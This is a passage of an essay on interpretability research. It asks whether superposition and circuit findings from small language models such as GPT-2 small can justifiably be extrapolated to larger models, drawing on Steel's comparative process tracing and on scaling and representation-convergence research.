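A defender can first distinguish the theory of superposition from the autoencoders used to find features. In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made each artificial activation by adding up a few of 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, so superposition was true by construction. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best found 43%, although all four reproduced about 71% of the variance. An autoencoder's failure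 is therefore no evidence against superposition, and its accurate reconstruction of activations is little evidence for it.

Other tests do distinguish trained networks and autoencoders from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe a study of a transformer trained on chess games, where researchers could compare the latents with the position on the board. Autoencoders scored 0.85 out of 1 at reconstructing the board from the trained transformer, and 0.01 from a random one. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues tested whether changing a few latents has the same effect as patching in an activation from another prompt. Autoencoders with random directions did much worse than trained ones. These tests show that training gives networks structure that autoencoders can find, but not that the features outnumber the dimensions.

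Another problem is that the toy model gives each feature one direction, whereas language models place numbers, days and months on circles and helices. An autoencoder may split such a curve into many separate latents. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which each concept adds a vector that may trace out a curve, with single directions as a special case. Features still add up under this definition, but the toy model's calculations of how many features fit, and how much they interfere, would have to be redone for curves. Shi and colleagues mention that a circle may instead arise when a layer compresses several correlated one-dimensional features, in which case no new definition is needed.

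There is good evidence that language models represent simpler concepts as directions in activation space. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds overwhelming support for this in earlier experiments, many of which changed a model's output by changing its activation along a direction. It adds that this doesn't mean every concept has a unique direction that researchers can separate cleanly from the others. There is also some evidence that language models actively deal with interference. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers disturbed the activations of large language models and saw signs that the models correct errors in particular features. A model without interference would have less need for this correction, though it might still need it to cope with other noise.

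Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself, and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, to carry over from their toy model to language models, but they never claimed that the model describes language models in detail. They were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes, and called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Toy models have remained useful for working out what superposition would imply. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), for example, uses one to study weights that exist only because features overlap, and describes these weights as a central obstacle to understanding a model's circuits as a whole.

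### What would count as a confirmed case?

To show superposition in a language model, researchers would have to name more properties than a layer has dimensions and recover them all from its activations. The two-feature example suggests a standard. If *d* properties are uncorrelated, any linear readout of *m* dimensions leaves on average at least (*d* − *m*)/*d* of their variance unexplained. For 1,536 properties in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the minimum is one half. If adding one ReLU per property to the readout left far less variance unexplained, that would show that the layer holds more recoverable properties than dimensions.

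The test would have to use only properties that researchers can't recover from a copy of the network with random weights, so that it measures what training added. It would also have to exclude combinations of properties, because a ReLU can compute "red and square" from separate features for colour and shape, and counting such combinations would inflate the total.

With such a measure, researchers could test Elhage and colleagues' riskier prediction that mixture-of-experts models have less superposition. They expected this because these models can have more neurons for the same compute, since only some of the neurons run on each token. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction. A fair comparison would need ordinary and mixture-of-experts models trained on the same text, with several training runs of each.

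## Can the inference be justified before the larger model is examined?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from studies that examined the larger model directly. Such a study can show that an inference from a smaller model was right, but the inference is most useful before anyone has examined the larger model. At that stage, researchers need another reason to trust the smaller model as a guide.

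### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel called this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. Suppose toxicologists know that a substance causes cancer in rats and want to know whether it does so in humans. Rats are a good guide only if the substance acts in a similar way in both species. But if the toxicologists knew how the substance acts in humans, they wouldn't need to study rats.

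*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) illustrates the problem with a simple example. In one population, *X* causes *Z*, which causes *Y*. To show that a second population is similar, a researcher might check that *X* causes *Z* and that *Z* causes *Y* there too. But those two findings already show that *X* leads to *Y* in the second population, so the evidence from the first population is no longer needed.

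One way to avoid the circle is to assume that findings carry over unless there is a known reason they wouldn't. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, objects that extrapolation then becomes easiest to justify when people know least, because they know of the fewest differences. Bartha's test has a similar weakness, since a target fails only if it has a known critical difference. This weakness is acceptable when deciding what to investigate, but not when deciding what to believe.

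Mechanistic Validity's *D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer* proposes a test of whether a circuit is independent of model size. A researcher finds the circuit separately in GPT-2 small, medium and large, then matches the heads by role and relative depth. If more than 70% of the larger model's circuit has a counterpart in the smaller model, the circuit counts as independent of size. The test can check an inference from GPT-2 small, but it can't justify one in advance, because the larger model's circuit must be found first. A determination rule, stating which properties of a model fix its circuits, would justify the inference without that step, but nobody has a well-supported one.

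Steel noted that extrapolation is worthwhile only when something limits direct study of the target. For a model with public weights, the main limits are time and compute, so researchers can check any one stage of a mechanism even if they can't check every stage. If a company releases only a model's answers, researchers can check only the answers, which many different mechanisms could produce. If nobody has trained the model yet, there is nothing to check. Steel's solution requires access to at least some of the stages.

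### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and humans

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from a mould that grows on food. It causes liver cancer in rats, but *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1* (Eaton, Williams and Coulombe, 2025) reports that mice developed no tumours even at 150,000 parts per billion. People exposed to aflatoxin had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Since giving people aflatoxin would be unethical, toxicologists had to decide whether rats or mice were the better guide to its effects on people.

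The liver processes aflatoxin in two phases. In phase I, enzymes turn it into a reactive form that can bind to DNA. In phase II, other enzymes neutralise this reactive form. Whatever escapes binds to DNA, producing what chemists call adducts, and these can lead to mutations and then to tumours:

aflatoxin → reactive form that escapes phase II → DNA adducts → mutations → cancer.

In Steel's method, comparative process tracing, researchers first work out the stages of a mechanism in the animal. They then compare the animal with humans only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter.

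Phase I is similar in all three species. On its own, it would even have pointed to the wrong animal, since Eaton and colleagues report that mouse liver preparations make the reactive form nearly twice as fast as rat preparations and about five times as fast as human ones. The important difference is in phase II, where mice neutralise the reactive form very efficiently and rats and humans don't. Human cells also developed the same characteristic mutation as rats. Steel concluded that the rat was the better model.

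The comparison didn't need to cover every stage, because a late stage can be evidence about earlier ones. If aflatoxin produces adducts in human cells, the earlier stages must have made enough of the reactive form and left enough of it intact, whichever enzymes were involved. Steel uses the term "bottleneck" for a stage through which all of the influence must pass.

This is better evidence for whether aflatoxin causes cancer in humans than for how much it causes. In the data Steel used, humans had more adducts than rats, which suggested that the effect in rats was a lower bound for humans. But a later review, *Aflatoxin B1*, describes a comparison of liver cells in which rat cells had the most adducts.

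### Does the circle return?

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, argue that Steel doesn't escape the circle. Each of his comparisons relied on a study of human material, and they think such studies make the rat experiments unnecessary.

But they also point out that the human studies measured changes in cells rather than cancer, so the rat experiments were still needed to link the damage to tumours. The experiments on human cells were needed too, because they showed that similar damage occurs in people. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* argues more generally that weak evidence from humans and stronger evidence from animals can together establish a causal claim. The source is redundant only if researchers directly check everything they want to infer about the target.

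A different objection matters more for neural networks. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, points out that Steel's argument shows only that a cause has the same effect in the target, not that it works through the same mechanism, since several mechanisms can produce the same effect. A toxicologist may only need to know that aflatoxin causes cancer, but an interpretability researcher is usually trying to establish the mechanism itself.

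Steel's formal result also assumes that the different routes from cause to effect don't work against each other. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small breaks this assumption because its negative name movers work against the correct name. Their counterpart in GPT-2 medium helps the correct name, so even if every stage in a larger model has a counterpart in GPT-2 small, a researcher still has to check whether each one helps or hurts the correct answer.

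### A procedure for circuits

Steel did not write about neural networks, but his method suggests the following procedure:

1. Divide the source mechanism into stages, and state what information each one receives and passes on.
2. List the ways in which each stage could differ in the target, starting with the known differences in design and training.
3. Find a late stage that much of the information has to pass through.
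4. Predict what will happen when that stage is changed in the target, then change it and see. Repeat this with randomly chosen heads as a control.
5. Separately check any difference that wouldn't show at the late stage.

For IOI, the name movers' queries at the last word are a good late stage, because in GPT-2 small the S-inhibition heads' signal about the repeated name arrives there. The table applies the second and fifth steps to Qwen2.5-7B.

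| Possible difference in Qwen2.5-7B | Would it show in the name movers' queries? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't detect the repeated name | Yes, because there would be no signal |
| It detects the repeated name with other heads or with MLP blocks | No |
| Its signal identifies the name rather than the name's position | Yes, with suitable prompts |
| Its apparent name movers attend to the right name but don't copy it | No, because copying happens afterwards |
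| It also finds the answer by another route | Only if the size of the effect is measured |

The researcher first has to find candidate name movers. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers of 28 heads, so measuring every head's direct effect on the answer takes 784 patches for each pair of prompts. Testing every connection between heads in different layers would take

(28 × 27 / 2) × 28 × 28 = 296,352,

and more if queries, keys and values were tested separately.

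The researcher can next check whether the candidate heads copy names by running names through the heads' weights, without IOI prompts, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 small. Khosrowi describes a similar partial test in public health. Before giving out insecticide-treated bed nets in a new region, researchers could find out whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes. This wouldn't show whether people will hang up the nets, just as the copying test doesn't show where the heads will attend.

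The researcher next tests what signal the candidates use to avoid the repeated name. The repeated name is the first of the two names in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the second in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". The researcher copies the candidates' queries at the last word of the second sentence into a run on the first. If the queries encode the repeated name's position, as they mostly do in GPT-2 small, the candidates should now avoid the second name, "Mary", and the model should answer "John". If the queries encode the name itself, they will carry a signal to avoid "Tom", who isn't in the first sentence, so the model will have no clear reason to prefer "John" or "Mary".

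An answer of "John" would be good evidence that Qwen2.5-7B detects the repetition and uses its position to steer the copying heads. It would be little evidence of how the model detects the repetition, because models differ in which heads they use for this and different heads could deliver the same signal. Russo's objection therefore applies to every stage before the queries, since the late stage is evidence of what those stages achieve but not of which components achieve it.

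### When there is more than one route

Howick and colleagues ask how researchers can know that they have found a real bottleneck. Their example is drugs that doctors expected to prevent sudden deaths by reducing extra heartbeats. In a trial of heart-attack patients, 4.5% of those who took one of two such drugs died of irregular heartbeats or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those who took a placebo. The drugs also acted through a mechanism that nobody had suspected.

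In a network, researchers can estimate how much of the information goes through a supposed bottleneck. As an invented example, suppose a model's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John" is 4 on the usual sentence and −4 when "Mary gave" replaces "John gave". If the name movers' queries carry all the relevant information, copying them from the altered sentence into the usual one should lower the difference from 4 to −4, a drop of 8. If the difference falls only to 1, a drop of 3, the queries account for 3/8 of the effect. MLP blocks or other heads must be responsible for the rest, and the test gives no evidence that this part works as it does in GPT-2 small.

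Even a change of 8 would not rule out backup name movers like those in GPT-2 small, because copying queries leaves the main ones in place. A researcher can mostly ignore these backup heads when explaining how the model normally answers, but not when predicting what will happen if the name movers are ablated.

Khosrowi similarly distinguishes attributing an effect already observed from predicting the effect of an intervention nobody has yet made. He thinks comparative process tracing is better suited to attribution, because data collected before an intervention may contain no evidence of how the target will respond. Aflatoxin was a case of attribution, since people had already been exposed and some had cancer. Pandey's ablation of heads involved in sycophancy was an intervention, and its effect in Gemma-2-2B did not predict its effect in models with 70 billion parameters.

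Compensation can also occur in the source. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes how compactin, the first statin, had almost no effect on cholesterol in rats. The drug blocks an enzyme that helps make cholesterol, but rats' livers responded by making more of the enzyme. Compactin did lower cholesterol in dogs and monkeys. Similarly, researchers who ablate a component in a small network and see no effect could wrongly conclude that its counterpart in a larger network is unimportant.

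### The training objective

If the larger model can't be examined at any stage, the inference needs a general reason to expect mechanisms to recur. One is that nearly all language models learn to predict the next token. Trott argues that induction heads are good candidates for recurrence because they operate on sequences of tokens, as does the training objective. Text contains many repetitions, so a model that can continue them makes better predictions.

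The experiment by Şahin and colleagues supports this causal link, because their model became much worse at copying when training gave it little reward for doing so.

The argument from the training objective is strongest for mechanisms that are simple, useful on much of the training text and hard to replace. It is weaker for the IOI circuit, because the objective rewards the right answer however the model finds it. The argument also doesn't rule out new mechanisms in larger models, which have the capacity for methods that smaller models can't fit.

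### Learning rarer skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a more specific theory, in which a model's knowledge and skills come in discrete units, called quanta, and models learn the most useful ones first. In this theory, a larger model learns the same units as a smaller one, and then learns additional, less useful ones.

Suppose that a model needs the *k*th unit with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(1 + *α*). The loss that remains after it has learned the first *n* units is then roughly proportional to

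*n*^−*α*.

This would explain why loss falls regularly as models grow, even if each skill appears suddenly. If *α* is 0.1, halving the remaining loss takes 2¹⁰ (1,024) times as many units. If each unit also takes up the same amount of capacity, the larger model needs 1,024 times as many parameters, which is a smaller gap than the one between GPT-2 small and Mistral's Large 4. The smaller model's skills would make up only about a thousandth of the larger model's skills, but they would be the ones it uses most often.

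This theory predicts that a larger model will keep the common skills of a smaller one and add rarer ones. Chinchilla's ability to match answers to their letters, which its 7-billion-parameter version lacked, fits this pattern. But a larger model could keep a skill without keeping the mechanism, for example by completing IOI sentences with a better method. The clearest evidence for the theory comes from small networks trained on an artificial mixture of subtasks, so applying it to language models is another argument from analogy.

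### Making a network wider

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) studied a more limited kind of growth. They compared networks with the same design but different widths (numbers of units per layer), adjusting the training settings for each width so that wide and narrow networks would learn features in comparable ways.

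Early in training, sufficiently wide networks had almost the same loss and made almost the same predictions on individual examples. Their internal representations were also similar. On a simple image task, the agreement lasted throughout training. On harder tasks, including language modelling, differences grew as training went on. Averaging the predictions of several narrow networks removed the differences caused by random starting weights, but the averaged networks still did worse than a single wide one, so random starting weights explained only part of the gap.

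These results give some reason to expect similar features in a version of GPT-2 small with wider layers but the same depth and training text, especially early in training. They give much less reason to expect similar features in Qwen2.5-7B, which is also deeper and was trained on different text. The results don't rule out new mechanisms forming late in training, even in the wider GPT-2.

### Do representations converge?

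In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the broadest claim, that models come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and more capable. One of their reasons is that the more tasks a model must handle, the fewer representations will work for all of them. To measure similarity, they checked whether items that are close together in one model's representation are also close together in another's. Better language models matched vision models more closely, although the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1.

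Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity measures tend to give higher scores to larger networks even when the networks have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence disappeared on measures that compare whole representations. The models' representations still matched in which items were close neighbours, so the criticism narrows the hypothesis without refuting it.

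Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) raise another doubt in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They compared small networks that draw the same picture. Some evolved through a long process in which people chose pictures they liked, while others learned to draw the picture by gradient descent, the usual training method. The networks' internal representations were very different, so identical outputs don't require similar representations. This finding is less relevant to a comparison of two language models, because developers train both by gradient descent and on far more than one output.

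If the hypothesis is right, it supports inferences between two large models better than inferences from a small model to a large one, because small models have converged less. Compatible with this, Trott found that previous-token heads in models of different sizes developed more similarly when both models were larger, though his largest had only 410 million parameters. The hypothesis also allows for new mechanisms in larger models. Two models could place John and Mary in similar positions among other names and still use different mechanisms to choose between them.

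### What replaces common descent?

Model organisms share ancestors with humans, which gives biologists a reason to trust them that none of these theories provides. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes the inference in two steps. If many related species have a trait, their common ancestor probably had it too. If humans descend from the same ancestor, they probably also have the trait, or a modified version of it. Evolution can change a mechanism only through small steps, each of which must produce a viable organism, and this limits how much two versions can diverge.

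Experiments show that genes inherited from a common ancestor can remain interchangeable long after two lineages separate. Human and yeast lineages separated about a billion years ago, yet *Advances and Applications in the Quest for Orthologs* reports that Edward Marcotte's laboratory could replace 43% of 414 essential yeast genes with the human versions. *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* states that the choice of species should depend on how widely a trait is conserved. Researchers can learn about gene regulation in many other organisms from fruit flies, but they need a vertebrate to study the liver because other animals don't have one.

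Even so, shared descent makes an inference plausible but does not guarantee it. More than half of the replacements in yeast failed. Athéa and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*, describe a gene for an important synaptic protein that also exists in a distant relative of animals, where the protein is found in the cell nucleus and does an unrelated job. They conclude that researchers can more reliably judge how far a finding applies by comparing several organisms than by relying on ancestry alone.

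A trial of the drug TGN1412 shows that an inference from close relatives can fail badly. Part of the receptor that the drug binds to is identical in humans and the monkeys used for testing. Six volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in monkeys, and the drug set off a violent immune reaction. A likely explanation is that a type of human immune cell has the receptor but the equivalent monkey cell doesn't, so humans had an additional mechanism even though the shared part worked in the same way.

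GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B have no common ancestor in this sense, because each began with its own random weights. Both use the transformer design, but that only limits which mechanisms they can form. If both models have S-inhibition heads, the similarity is more like convergent evolution, in which similar problems lead to similar solutions. Their shared objective, design and training text would explain it without one model's mechanism having to be a modification of the other's.

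Some networks inherit weights from other networks. For example, Kapl and colleagues grew a deep model from a four-layer one, and a chat assistant usually inherits the weights of a base model. For these pairs, researchers can argue from descent much as biologists do, though further training can still add or replace mechanisms.

When biologists can't rely on common descent, they can look for results that hold across many dissimilar species and try to explain the exceptions. The failure of compactin in rats became much less worrying once researchers knew how rats' livers compensated. For IOI, the equivalent would be to explain why Pythia 1B depends on previous-token heads and OLMo 1B doesn't. Trott hopes such work will lead to a "phylogeny" of models, a classification that predicts which pairs share a mechanism and in what respects. Despite the name, it would have to group most models by design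 and training rather than ancestry.

### Would automation make the inference unnecessary?

If software could find and explain the circuits in any new model, researchers would have less need to infer them from a smaller one. Trott gives two replies to this objection. First, a theory of when findings generalise is also a theory of what makes two models alike, so it would itself be a sign of progress. Second, if automated methods produced descriptions of thousands of models, researchers would need concepts such as his five axes to make sense of the similarities and differences.

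These are good reasons to want a theory, but anyone who gives them has mostly conceded that researchers could manage without inferences about individual models. How close researchers are to managing without them depends on which part of the work is automated. According to Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, software has become much better at locating circuits, but explaining what the components do still takes a lot of labour. They built an agent that observes a component, proposes an explanation and tests it by intervening on the network. They ran it with four language models on 84 semi-synthetic circuits, which have reference explanations for 163 components. The agent produced useful explanations with all four models, though none was best throughout. They also applied it to an arithmetic circuit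 in Llama-3-8B.

As these agents improve, the objection will become stronger for models with public weights. It doesn't apply when a model hasn't been trained yet or when outside researchers can't see its weights.

Automation also depends on an inference. Khan and colleagues could score their agent because they had reference explanations for the circuits in their benchmark. Nobody has those for most circuits in the largest models, so trusting the agent there means assuming that its accuracy carries over from the benchmark. Researchers can partly check this assumption with Steel's method, using each of the agent's explanations to predict the effect of an intervention the agent hadn't tried. They would start with the components it is most likely to have misunderstood, such as those with backups.
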